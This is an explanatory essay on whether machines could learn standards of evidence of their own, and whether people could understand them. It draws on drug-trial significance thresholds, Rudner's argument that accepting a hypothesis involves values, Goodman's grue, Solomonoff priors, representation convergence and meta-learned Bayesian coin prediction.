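# Can AI systems learn their own standards of justification, and would people understand them?

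## What a standard of evidence is, and what it would mean for a machine to learn one

A standard of evidence, or justification criterion, determines when evidence or argument is good enough to support a belief. Some standards are written down, such as the burden of proof in a criminal court or a journal's rules for statistics. Others exist only in practice. An experienced doctor, for example, may ignore one symptom and act on another without being able to state the rule. People teach these standards to each other and build them into machines by programming rules or training on examples of human judgement. It is an open question whether a machine could learn such standards without being taught them, and whether people could understand the standards it learned. A related question is how much of a human standard people can pass on to a machine.

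### The significance threshold in a drug trial

A company that wants to sell a new drug gives it to a randomly chosen half of a group of patients and gives the rest a placebo. More of the patients who took the drug recover. That difference is evidence, meaning an observation that bears on whether some claim is true. The claim here is "this drug works", and a person who takes it to be true believes it. The belief is justified if the grounds for it are good enough. A belief can be true without being justified. *Epistemic justification in (Hu)man and Machine* gives the example of a program that picks its answers at random from a list. The program will sometimes pick the correct answer, but nobody would call that answer justified.

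Patients recover for many reasons, so a useless drug will sometimes beat the placebo by luck, and a regulator needs a rule for how large a difference to demand. According to *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, trials that use conventional statistics almost always cap the chance of a false positive at 2.5%. In the simplest case, the statistician assumes that the drug does nothing and calculates how often luck alone would produce a benefit at least as large as the one observed. The drug passes only if the answer is 2.5% or less.

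In this example the verdict is "the drug works", and the criterion is the 0.025 rule. The reasons for preferring that criterion are what the regulator would say to someone who proposed 0.01 or 0.10 instead. Two regulators can reach the same verdict by different criteria. They can also use the same criterion for different reasons, one because she has weighed the harms and the other because everybody else uses it. Likewise, a program that matched every FDA verdict might still be following a different rule, and the match would not show whether that rule was a good one.

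The 0.025 figure is the chance that a useless drug passes its trial, not the chance that an approved drug is useless. Suppose 1,000 drugs go to trial, 100 of them work, and the trials catch 90% of the working ones. Then 90 working drugs pass, along with 2.5% of the 900 useless ones, or about 22, so roughly one approved drug in five is useless. If 500 of the 1,000 had worked, under 3% of approved drugs would be useless, even with the same criterion.

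Bayesian statistics takes that background into account. It starts from a prior, the weight given to each hypothesis before seeing the evidence at hand, and combines it with the data to get a posterior probability. The criterion the FDA describes for such trials usually has the form

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that would count as a benefit, and c is the probability the regulator demands. The guidance gives several ways to choose a and c. The statistician can tune them until the false positive rate comes out at the familiar 0.025. Or the regulator can take the posterior at face value and ask whether the leftover chance of failure (2%, if c is 0.98) is small enough in the circumstances. The regulator can also set them so as to minimise the expected loss from approving drugs that don't work and turning away drugs that do. So the same data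 can face different criteria, and each comes with its own reasons.

### Takagi's argument

If the regulator's criterion is one option among several, there may be better ones that no person has thought of. In *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023), independent researcher Shiro Takagi considers this possibility for research in general. He asks what it would take for a machine to do research on its own, which means formulating questions, generating hypotheses and verifying them. Standards of evidence belong mainly to verification.

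His argument relies on truth-conducive methods, which are methods that tend to yield true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman built a theory of justification on this idea in 1979, though philosophers dispute whether reliability alone justifies a belief. Reliability also depends on the domain. For example, a rule that sorts good antibiotics from bad may do poorly on antidepressants.

With that in place, the argument goes like this:

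1. Nobody has shown that human methods of justification are the most truth-conducive ones possible.
2. So better methods may exist.
3. We can assess how truth-conducive a method is without appealing to human value judgements.
4. So a machine might devise and assess such methods by itself.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Randomised trials became standard in medicine only in the twentieth century, and it would be odd if today's methods were the last improvement. But if current methods have not been shown to be optimal, it follows only that better ones might exist. Whether a machine would find them, and how long the search would take, are still open questions. The paper's title describes it as speculative, which is fair.

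Takagi himself raises two considerations on the other side. First, what counts as known depends on the knower. If a machine establishes a result by a standard that no person can follow, the result is arguably known to the machine but still unknown to us, and it isn't obvious that science has gained much. Second, he thinks that prototypes should begin by mastering human methods. This is sensible engineering, because it gives the builders something to check the machine against. But once a machine has learned our methods, we can no longer find out what it would have come up with without them.

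Developers have built several AI research agents since Takagi wrote, and the question has become more practical. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, call for a programme to turn aims such as understanding, surprise and novelty into objectives that a computer can calculate and that are not modelled specifically on humans. Someone still has to define those objectives, and Takagi's third premise takes for granted that human values can be kept out of that process.

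### Rudner's argument that accepting a hypothesis involves values

Seventy years before Takagi, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that values are part of the scientific method itself. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely. Whoever accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. This argument is tighter than the usual case for the view, which was that scientists choose their topics by their interests and bring their prejudices into the laboratory. Rudner found that case weak because a critic can reply that choosing a topic comes before the science starts and that a good scientist keeps prejudice out.

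Rudner compares two quality-control claims, one that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient and the other that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects. Anyone would want far more confidence in the claim about the drug. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they settled for that level of assurance. Quoting a statistics textbook, he notes that there is "nothing sacred" about the significance levels in common use at the time (5%, 1% and 0.3%).

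A little arithmetic makes the argument exact. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, given the evidence. Let A be the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Correct decisions cost nothing. Then:

- Accepting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A.
- Rejecting goes wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × R.

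Accepting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × A is less than p × R. Adding p × A to both sides gives A < p × (A + R), and so the rule is to accept when

p > A / (A + R)

The threshold for accepting a hypothesis depends only on the ratio of the two losses. Suppose a false acceptance has a loss of 1 and a false rejection a loss of 9, as might be the case for a cheap and harmless treatment for a deadly disease. The threshold is then 1/10, so it can make sense to accept the hypothesis, at least in the sense of using the treatment, even when it is probably false. If the losses are swapped, as with Rudner's toxic ingredient, the threshold is 9/10. For a hypothesis with a probability of one half, accepting has an expected loss of 0.5 and rejecting 4.5 under the first set of losses, so we accept. Under the second set, the expected losses are reversed and we reject, although the evidence and the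 probability are the same.

The rule also works backwards. A regulator who demands a posterior probability of 0.98 is behaving as if approving a useless drug were 49 times as bad as refusing a good one, whether or not anyone at the agency has ever thought about it in those terms. (This assumes that the regulator must decide now. If it can pay for more data, there will be a middle range of probabilities where the best choice is to wait.)

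*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) does a calculation of this kind for real diseases. It calculates the false positive rate that best balances the harms of the two errors and compares it with the standard 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and, according to the paper, had no existing therapy, the best rate was 27.9%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%. (These are error rates among useless drugs, not values of p, so a higher number means a laxer standard.) The exact figures are only as good as the estimates of harm behind them, but a gap of more than twentyfold between two cancers is hard to reconcile with the idea that one threshold follows from the logic of evidence alone.

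Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements by reporting only the probability p of a hypothesis and letting somebody else decide what to do about it. In his view, determining that the probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, and accepting any hypothesis requires value judgements.

This reply seems too quick. Someone can be 70% confident of something without accepting the statement "my confidence is 70%". And if every probability required an act of acceptance, each of those acts would require a further probability, and so on without end. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that the criticism of Rudner's argument was justified. She then defends a narrower and more plausible version of his conclusion, which applies to scientists who advise policy makers. Her defence draws on the form in which they must communicate their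 results and on the difference between private and public decisions.

A program can compute a probability of 0.7 from a prior and some data and print it without applying any threshold. When the same program approves a drug, or decides that a result is solid enough to build the next experiment on, it applies a threshold, which implies a view about how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### How much of Takagi's premise survives

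The problem for Takagi's third premise is that there are two ways to miss the truth. A method that accepts everything never misses a true hypothesis, and a method that accepts nothing never falls for a false one. "Tends to yield true beliefs rather than false ones" does not say how to trade the first virtue against the second. Imagine three tests, each applied to 500 true hypotheses and 500 false ones:

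| Test | False ones accepted | True ones rejected | Total cost if both errors cost 1 | Total cost if a false acceptance costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 110 | 190 |
| B | 50 | 25 | 75 | 475 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 25 | 65 |

Test C is the best of the three, however serious each kind of error is, because it makes fewer of both. If a machine found test C, people could recognise it as a better method without making a value judgement. To choose between A and B, someone has to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

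So the premise holds in part. A machine can count a method's errors, or see that one method makes fewer errors of both kinds than another, without judging what matters. A method that only reports accurate probabilities can also leave its users to decide how bad each kind of error is. But if one method makes fewer errors of one kind and more of the other, a machine needs to weight the two kinds before it can rank the methods. It could get the weighting from the goal its designers gave it, in which case human values shaped that goal and need not be added later. There would still be a good deal for machines to discover, because the weighting doesn't determine which evidence to look at or how to combine it.

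A second condition, which has nothing to do with values, is that someone must be able to find out which hypotheses were true. Otherwise, no one can count the errors. Everyone can see the result of a finished chess game, but people usually check a drug trial by running more trials, which they judge by the standards they already have.

### "From scratch" and "meaningful to humans"

It follows that no machine learns a standard from nothing. People do not either, as Takagi points out. "From scratch" will therefore mean without human examples or instructions about how to judge, and it is always a matter of degree, because people still supply other things. Take a machine that is to learn how to judge drug trials:

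| What people supply | What it would be for the drug-trial machine |
|---|---|
| Goal | A score for each verdict, with a penalty for each kind of error |
| Data | Records of past trials, and what later became of the drugs |
| Representation | The form in which the records arrive, and the kinds of rule the machine is able to express |
| Examples | Verdicts by human reviewers, or a textbook on how to reach them |

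A machine that gets all four is mostly learning our standard. If we take away the examples, the rule it learns is its own in an important sense, although the other three still limit what it could find. The representation is the easiest to overlook. If the records list each patient's age and blood pressure but not the hospital, the machine cannot learn to give less weight to results that come from a single hospital.

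"Meaningful to humans" also comes in degrees, and three are enough here. At the lowest, people can state the standard in words or in a short, readable formula. (Printing out the millions of numbers inside a neural network would not count.) At the second, they can use it, applying it to new cases themselves and reaching the same verdicts as the machine. At the highest, they can endorse it, meaning they see why passing the test is a good reason to believe the claim and would be willing to rely on it without the machine's track record as support. A reviewer might be able to state and correctly apply the rule "distrust trials that enrolled most of their patients in the spring", but not endorse it, because they have no idea why it works.

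Human standards do not always reach the highest grade either. Any statistician can state and use the 0.025 rule, but going by Montazerhodjat and Lo's figures, nobody should endorse it for pancreatic cancer.

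## Goodman's "grue": why the same evidence can support rival standards

Two regulators who disagree about the 0.025 rule can still agree about which hypothesis a trial's results support. In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman described a case where even that is unclear. Two hypotheses fit every observation so far but make contradictory predictions about the next one. One of them is plainly silly, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it.

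### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

Goodman began from the fact that observations do not always support the generalisations they fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives his examples. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that all the men in the room are. The two inferences have the same form, so something other than form must explain why the evidence supports only the first.

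He then invented a word. Pick a future date, say 1 January 2030. A thing is *grue* if

- someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or
- nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue.

An emerald doesn't have to change colour to be grue. If a miner digs up a blue emerald in 2031, it is grue, and it was blue in the ground all along.

Now take a gemologist whose notebook records 10,000 emeralds, all green. She examined every one of them before 2030, so by the definition every one of them is also grue. Her notebook fits two hypotheses:

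| Emerald | If all emeralds are green | If all emeralds are grue |
|---|---|---|
| First examined in 1990 | Green | Green |
| First examined in 2026 | Green | Green |
| First examined in 2031 | Green | Blue |

If each observed instance of a generalisation adds to its support, both hypotheses are equally supported, with 10,000 instances each. Observing more emeralds before 2030 will not favour either one. The date is also arbitrary, so infinitely many hypotheses of this kind fit the notebook equally well.

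Nobody expects emeralds to be blue in 2031, but a machine that predicted this would have made no mistakes so far, so its builders could not discover the problem by checking its record.

### Why "grue is more complicated" depends on the language

Goodman defined a partner word, *bleen*, to answer the objection that "grue" has a date in its definition and "green" does not. A thing is bleen if someone examines it before 2030 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to say that a thing is green if someone examines it before 2030 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. In that language, the definition of "green" contains the date. The two sets of definitions are the same sentences with the words swapped, so no test based only on their form will favour ours.

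Something like this could happen to a machine by accident. For example, a camera's software might be set to swap its green and blue channels on 1 January 2030, and a learner might receive only the channel readings. Before that date, every emerald lights up channel 2. For this learner, "lights up channel 2" is a basic property that involves no date, yet it applies to green things before 2030 and blue things afterwards. If the learner expects emeralds to keep lighting up channel 2, in our terms it expects them to be blue from 2030. The images from before 2030 would not reveal this.

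Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, thinks that Goodman's symmetry proves less than it seems to. If somebody redefines only the colour words, plenty of ordinary facts still distinguish green from grue, and a good account of induction can use them. The scheduled software update in the camera example is such a fact. If somebody instead redefines everything, so that all of science is written in grue-like terms, the two descriptions may well be the same facts in two notations. Physicists treat gravitational potentials this way, because adding a constant to the potential everywhere changes the numbers but no planet's motion. On Norton's view, the symmetry defeats a crude rule of induction that lets us generalise from any property. The much older problem remains that any pattern can continue in many ways.

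Norton seems right that a learner with a rich picture of the world does not face a perfect symmetry. But Goodman's older problem still leaves open whether machines would arrive at our standards. A learner can use the fact about the software update only if it has that fact and already treats such facts as relevant, and what it treats as relevant is part of its standard of evidence.

### Entrenchment and an inherited sense of similarity

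Goodman's *The New Riddle of Induction* argues that inductive rules are justified in the same way as deductive ones. We justify a deductive argument by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and we justify the rules by showing that they fit the arguments we accept. When a rule and an argument clash, we give up whichever we are less attached to. Goodman admits that this is circular but thinks the circle is harmless and that no further justification is needed, so he does not look for a proof that "green" is the right word to generalise with.

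To rule out "grue", Goodman added a theory of *entrenchment*. People have made many predictions with "green", and with other words for the same things, but practically none with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses have the same track record, the one with the better entrenched words overrides the other. A hypothesis is fit to use for prediction if it has some support, no counterexamples and cases left to check, and if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden.

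Goodman's rule is a plausible description of what people do, but as a guide for machines it has an awkward consequence, because it makes the right prediction depend on whose history we consult. A machine that had spent years predicting successfully with grue-like terms would be right, by this rule, to go on using them. For a machine with no history, neither "green" nor "grue" would be entrenched, so neither hypothesis would override the other. Goodman classes both hypotheses as *nonprojectible* in that case, so the machine would have no basis for predicting anything about the next emerald unless someone gave it a vocabulary to start from.

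In *Natural Kinds*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) connects the grue puzzle to an innate ability to sort things into kinds, so he places the preference earlier than language. Two green emeralds strike us as more alike than a green one and a blue one, and we expect similar things to behave similarly. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he credits natural selection for this sense of similarity, at least insofar as it fits the regularities of nature well enough for our simplest expectations to succeed. Science later revises it, until two things count as similar if they are interchangeable in our best theories, however they look.

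Quine's answer offers more hope of agreement than Goodman's. A machine's initial sense of similarity comes from its architecture and the form of its data rather than from evolution, so it may differ greatly from ours. But if each side keeps revising its sense of similarity when its predictions fail, the two could move closer together.

Natural selection, however, has the same limitation as the gemologist's evidence. All of our ancestors lived before 2030, so a creature that sorted by grue would have found as many ripe fruits as one that sorted by green. Evolution can explain why we sort as we do, but it doesn't show that this way of sorting will keep working. The strongest point in green's favor here is that an eye that sorts by green is simpler to build, because it doesn't have to track the date. This is one of the ordinary physical asymmetries to which Norton appeals.

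Engineers can avoid this problem by giving the machine the kinds that people already use. In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), the computer scientist John McCarthy counts natural kinds among the philosophical problems that AI must evade to succeed. That is reasonable advice for building a working system, but not for finding out what a machine would come up with by itself.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

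The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), generalises part of Goodman's point. According to the theorem, all learning methods have the same expected accuracy on cases outside their training data if we average over every possible way of labelling those cases and give each way equal weight.

For example, suppose there are ten emeralds, each green or blue, and the seven found so far are all green. The other three can come out in eight ways, from green-green-green to blue-blue-blue. Predicting green each time gets all three right in one of those ways, two right in three ways, one right in three ways, and none right in one way. That makes 12 correct predictions across the eight ways, or an average of 1.5 out of 3. Predicting blue each time or tossing a coin also averages 1.5, so the seven green emeralds make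 no difference to which method does better on average.

The theorem gives all eight continuations equal weight, which amounts to assuming that past emeralds carry no information about future ones. Nobody could learn in such a world, but we have no particular reason to think that we live in one. The theorem only rules out a method that does better than the rest whatever the world is like. Some learners can still do much better than others in our world, as they evidently do.

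This adds a condition to Takagi's premise that a machine can assess how truth-conducive a method is without human value judgements. The machine can count a method's past errors, but inferring from that record that the method will keep doing well is another prediction of the kind Goodman was asking about. Adopting the policy "use whichever method has done best so far" does not help, because that policy is itself a learning method and the theorem covers it too.

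### Solomonoff's prior and the invariance theorem

If some continuations must get more weight than others, a natural idea is to favour simple ones. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, turned this into mathematics in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964). Write each hypothesis as a computer program that produces the observations it predicts. Let K(h) be the length in bits of the shortest program for hypothesis h. The prior weight of h is then

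w(h) = 2^(−K(h))

so each extra bit halves the weight. (In the full theory every program that gives the right output contributes, and not only the shortest.)

The programs have to be in some language, and Goodman's objection comes straight back: a language with "grue" built in makes the grue hypothesis short. The *invariance theorem* limits the damage. Call a language universal if it can express any program that a computer can run. Let U and V be two universal languages. Anyone can run a V program on a U machine by putting an interpreter in front of it, which is a program written in U that carries out instructions written in V. If the interpreter is c bits long, then

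K_U(h) ≤ K_V(h) + c

for every hypothesis h. The same reasoning works in the other direction, with an interpreter for U written in V. If c is the length of the longer interpreter, the two description lengths never differ by more than c bits, and the prior weights never differ by more than a factor of about 2^c.

The constant c doesn't depend on the hypothesis. A difference of 50 bits is negligible next to the length of a hypothesis that takes a million bits to write down, but it changes the hypothesis's weight by a factor of 2^50, or about 1.1 × 10^15. Fifty bits is roughly six typed characters, and most interpreters are far longer.

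Here is how it could go with two learners, one whose language has "green" built in and one whose language has "grue":

| | Language with "green" | Language with "grue" |
|---|---|---|
| Length of "all emeralds are green" | 100 bits | 150 bits |
| Length of "all emeralds are grue" | 150 bits | 100 bits |
| Prior odds, green to grue | 2^50 to 1 | 1 to 2^50 |

Each hypothesis's description length changes by exactly 50 bits between the languages, which the theorem allows. Since one gets longer and the other gets shorter, the learners' odds differ by a factor of 2^100, and the learners are almost certain of opposite conclusions.

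Bayes' rule gives the new odds as the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. An emerald observed in 2026 will be green with probability 1 whether all emeralds are green or all are grue, so the ratio is 1. Even a million such observations leave the learners' odds, and therefore their disagreement, unchanged.

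Suppose that emeralds are green and that the learners misread a colour 1% of the time. Each green emerald first examined after 1 January 2030 is then 99 times as probable on the green hypothesis as on the grue one. Eight of them multiply the odds in favour of green by 99^8, or about 9 × 10^15. This overturns the second learner's initial odds of 2^50 to 1 for grue and leaves it favouring green by about 8 to 1.

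Reassuringly, the second learner will also be badly surprised at most 150 times, however long it runs. Here a bad surprise means giving less than half its confidence to what actually happens, and for simplicity we assume that its observations are free of error and its hypotheses make definite predictions. Its prior weights add up to no more than 1, and each bad surprise eliminates hypotheses that held more than half of the remaining weight. The true hypothesis has weight 2^(−150) and is never eliminated, so the total can't fall below that weight and can't halve more than 150 times.

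So two learners with very different languages will eventually make much the same predictions. But the bound limits how many bad surprises there are, not when they come. There is a grue for 2030, another for 2040 and another for 2400, and a learner that favours one of them will show no sign of it until its date arrives. (No program can compute Solomonoff's weights exactly, either. Real learners have some other prior, which researchers can sometimes measure in trained networks.)

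### Minsky's argument that simple ideas have few rivals

One could still argue that the strange languages are possible but that nothing would ever grow up using one. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, makes this argument about extraterrestrials in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky, 1985). He thinks we could talk with them if they cooperated, because they would think like us for two reasons. First, every intelligence has limited space, time and materials, so it needs ways of representing objects, causes and goals to manage those resources. Second, some ideas are far simpler than any other idea that could do the same job, so any mind that grows by trying simple things first will find them.

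He supports the second reason with an experiment. With his student Daniel Bobrow, he set out to list all possible Turing machines (the simplest general model of a computer), starting with those that had the fewest rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped at once, many erased their input, and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. Any machine that counted in a different way would need so many more rules that a search would find the ordinary kind many times first.

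Arithmetic is also hard to change in small ways. Minsky invites the reader to build a number system that leaves out 4. If 2 plus 2 is now 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. After enough repairs, the result is ordinary arithmetic with new names for the numbers. Minsky also considers a case close to grue, in which two people use the word "green" to mean different things without noticing. He expects one meaning to be vastly more complicated than the other, so both people will almost certainly have learned the simple one.

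The main problem with this is the constant c. "Simpler" here means having fewer rules in Turing's format, and another format would order the machines differently. The invariance theorem makes the choice of format unimportant for very long descriptions, but Minsky's argument is about very short ones. A counting machine may take only a few dozen bits to describe, so a constant of 50 bits could exceed the length of the whole description. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that machines this simple would keep their order in another format.

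The worry about rivals has a decent answer in the case of counting. Every practical programming language can express counting briefly, and all minds have to run on the same physics, which makes some operations easy for all of them. The case is weaker for other ideas, such as causes and goals. Minsky gives reasons why these should be useful to any problem-solver, but he has no experiment to show that they lack rivals. He calls his arguments "very weak", and he expects sparseness to fail at some point because complicated things allow all sorts of variations. Standards of evidence for medicine or history are complicated, so they may vary in this way too. He also grants that beings who had evolved far beyond us might have concerns that we could not understand.

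### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

Minsky argued that aliens would share our ideas because of how minds grow. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we could not make sense of a being that shared none of them. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued against the view that people or cultures can organise experience with conceptual schemes so different that nothing in one translates into another.

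Davidson's argument depends on what it takes to recognise a language. To treat someone's noises as speech, we have to credit the speaker with beliefs and intentions, and it is doubtful that we can credit anyone with detailed beliefs without translating what they say. If a scheme instead counts as a scheme because it fits the facts, then one that fits all possible evidence is simply true, and an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". Davidson thinks we do not understand what it would mean for sentences to be true in a language we cannot translate.

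Davidson does allow for partial failures of translation. If a friend looks at a ketch and admires the "yawl", he may have misjudged the boat or he may use the word differently. We decide which by assuming that he is right about most other things. Davidson calls this policy charity. Anyone who wants to understand a stranger has to adopt it, because nobody could identify a disagreement without a great deal of background agreement.

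One reply is that small differences might add up. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they seemed to say so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them.

The most serious objection to Davidson's argument is that it draws a conclusion about what could exist from what we could recognise. Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), imagines people whose mental development stops at the age of nine. They could never grasp some of the theories that adults understand. If one of them used Davidson's argument to conclude that no such theories exist, he would be wrong, and we may be in the same position relative to something cleverer than us. A machine can also show without speech that it has discovered something. We can see that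 a program wins its games, or that its predictions come true, without being able to translate anything that goes on inside it.

Even if Davidson is right, his argument supports shared standards less than it may seem to. He warns against concluding that everyone shares a single scheme, because if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either. "Grue" is also translatable, since its definition took only two lines of English. Suppose an interpreter in 2026 hears an alien apply the word "zib" to every emerald. Under the principle of charity, she should pick a meaning that makes the alien right, and both "green" and "grue" do. She will presumably choose "green", because it is simpler in her language. If the alien means "grue", she has to ask what the emeralds of 2031 will look like to discover her mistake. Even then, by Davidson's account, no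 general principle settles whether the alien has a different concept or just an odd belief about emeralds.

Agreement between a machine and people on ordinary cases is also weak evidence that they share a standard. Researchers can learn more by testing cases where rival standards would give different answers.

### Shared representations in neural networks

Minsky hoped that more computing power would allow a wider search of the space of simple machines. Researchers have since trained thousands of neural networks and can compare what they learned. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) claims that as networks become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even when one network learned from images and another from text. It suggests that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality that produces both the images and the text.

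Their main measure uses about a thousand pictures with captions. A vision network processes the pictures and a language model processes the captions. Each network turns each item into a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. For each item, the measure counts how many of its ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. If two out of ten match, the score is 0.2. Better language models scored higher against vision networks, but the best score was only about 0.16 out of 1. Chance alone would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a substantial difference.

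Later tests have given mixed results. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a program to convert one text model's representations into another's without showing it the same text in both forms. The converted points landed close to where the second model would have put them, which would hardly be possible if the two spaces had unrelated shapes. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual similarity scores rise with the size of a network for purely statistical reasons. Once they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still agreed about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are, which leaves a more modest but better supported claim than the original.

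None of these networks learned from scratch, as a test of Minsky's idea would require. People wrote the texts and captions and chose what to photograph, so some of the agreement may come from us. Networks can also agree with each other on things we don't share, such as predictive features in images that people don't perceive.

If Quine is right that we generalise by similarity, then two learners who agree about which things are similar will often make similar guesses about new cases, which is some reason to expect them to agree partially about evidence. But a standard of evidence also includes prior weights and a threshold for acceptance. Two networks with identical concepts of drug, placebo and recovery could still disagree about a drug that has passed a trial with the error rates from the earlier example. If the first starts with a 10% probability that a candidate drug works and the second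 with 50%, the trial result raises those probabilities to 80% and 97% respectively. If both accept a claim at 90%, only the second accepts that the drug works.

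## Sequence predictors that arrive at Bayes' rule

The verdict on a drug can depend on the prior a network starts with, and a network can get its prior from practice. A network trained to make predictions on thousands of small tasks learns what to expect of a new task and how far each observation should change that expectation. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. Nobody programs in a rule for weighing evidence, but in simple cases the network ends up very close to Bayes' rule, which people already knew.

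### Training a network on thousands of coins

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe a training procedure that works as follows when the task is to predict coin tosses:

1. The computer draws a coin at random from a collection. Each coin has a fixed bias, meaning its probability of landing heads, and the network never sees it.
2. Before each toss, the network outputs a probability of heads. It then sees the result and updates its memory.
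3. The network pays a penalty of −log(the probability it gave to what happened). If it gave heads 0.9, it pays 0.11 when the coin lands heads and 2.30 when it lands tails (using natural logarithms).
4. After a batch of coins, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the total penalty. The memory starts afresh with every coin.

After training, the weights no longer change, so the network can learn about a new coin only through its memory. Its standard of evidence is how its memory and predictions respond to each toss.

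### Why the logarithmic penalty leads to Bayes' rule

Take all the training sequences that begin with the same ten tosses. The network has seen the same thing in every one of them, so it must give the same probability of heads, p, for the eleventh toss. Let q be the fraction of these sequences in which the eleventh toss is heads. The network's average penalty on that toss is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

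The slope of L is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). This is negative when p is below q, zero when p equals q and positive when p is above q. The penalty is therefore lowest when the network reports the true frequency, p = q.

That frequency depends on which coins produced the sequences. Write x for the ten tosses. Coins with bias θ make up a share P(θ) of the collection, and each produces x with probability P(x | θ). Among the sequences that begin with x, the share that came from such coins is

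P(θ | x) = P(θ) P(x | θ) / (the sum of P(θ) P(x | θ) over all biases)

This is Bayes' rule, with the make-up of the collection as the prior. A coin with bias θ lands heads next with probability θ, so

q = the sum of θ × P(θ | x) over all biases

A Bayesian who knew the collection would make exactly this prediction. The network can make it without computing the sum because the frequencies it fits in its training data already obey Bayes' rule.

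The argument shows which predictor has the lowest penalty, but not that training will produce it. Ortega and colleagues point out that the network must be able to express that predictor and have enough memory, and that training must find the minimum.

### Seven heads in ten tosses

Suppose every bias from 0 to 1 is equally common in the collection. A particular sequence with h heads and t tails turns up with probability h! t! / (h + t + 1)!. For seven heads and three tails this is 7! 3! / 11!, and for the same sequence with another head on the end it is 8! 3! / 12!. After the first sequence, a fully trained network should predict heads with probability 8/12, which is the second number divided by the first. In general, the best prediction is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2).

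Predicting 8/12 gives an average penalty of 0.637. Predicting 7/10, the frequency observed so far, may seem more natural, but its average penalty is higher, at 0.639, and the penalty for 1/2 is 0.693. The differences are small, so a network presumably needs a lot of training to find the best answer.

Now suppose that half the coins in the collection are fair and half have two heads. A single tail shows that the coin is fair, so after seven heads in ten tosses the best prediction is 1/2. Here are the best predictions for both collections:

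| Tosses so far | All biases equally common | Half fair, half two-headed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 7 heads, 3 tails | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 10 heads | 0.917 | 0.9995 |

Both columns come from the same updating rule, and the numbers differ only because the training coins differed. Applying the same threshold to both, such as 0.6, would give opposite verdicts after seven heads in ten tosses, as with the two networks that judged the drug.

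More evidence may not bring the two coin predictors together. If the coin really lands heads 70% of the time, the predictor for the uniform collection will approach 0.7. The predictor for fair and two-headed coins will stay at 1/2 after any number of tosses, because its prior gives a coin with a bias of 0.7 no weight at all. (The green and grue learners could eventually agree because each gave the other's hypothesis some weight.)

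### Comparing trained networks with the exact answer

To predict a coin from the uniform collection, a predictor only needs to remember how many heads and how many tails have come up. Heads-tails and tails-heads should therefore lead to the same memory state. As an illustration, Ortega and colleagues trained a single small network, with 20 memory cells, on 1,000 batches of 100 coins, with ten tosses per coin. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid much like the theoretical one, with one position for each pair of counts.

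A year later, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). They chose 14 kinds of task for which they could calculate the best possible behaviour. Ten were prediction tasks, with observations such as coin tosses or draws from a bell curve. The other four were "two-armed bandits", in which the player repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payouts and has to balance trying both against pulling the one that seems better. For each kind of task, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and tested them on 500 episodes of 20 steps.

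The trained networks' behaviour was "virtually indistinguishable" from that of the optimal agents. The ten networks behaved differently early in training but much the same by the end. Three of the tasks used coins and differed only in how common each bias was. By the paper's updating formula, after seven heads in ten tosses, the best estimate of the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.667 if all biases are equally common, 0.682 if strong biases are more common, and 0.5 if most coins favour tails.

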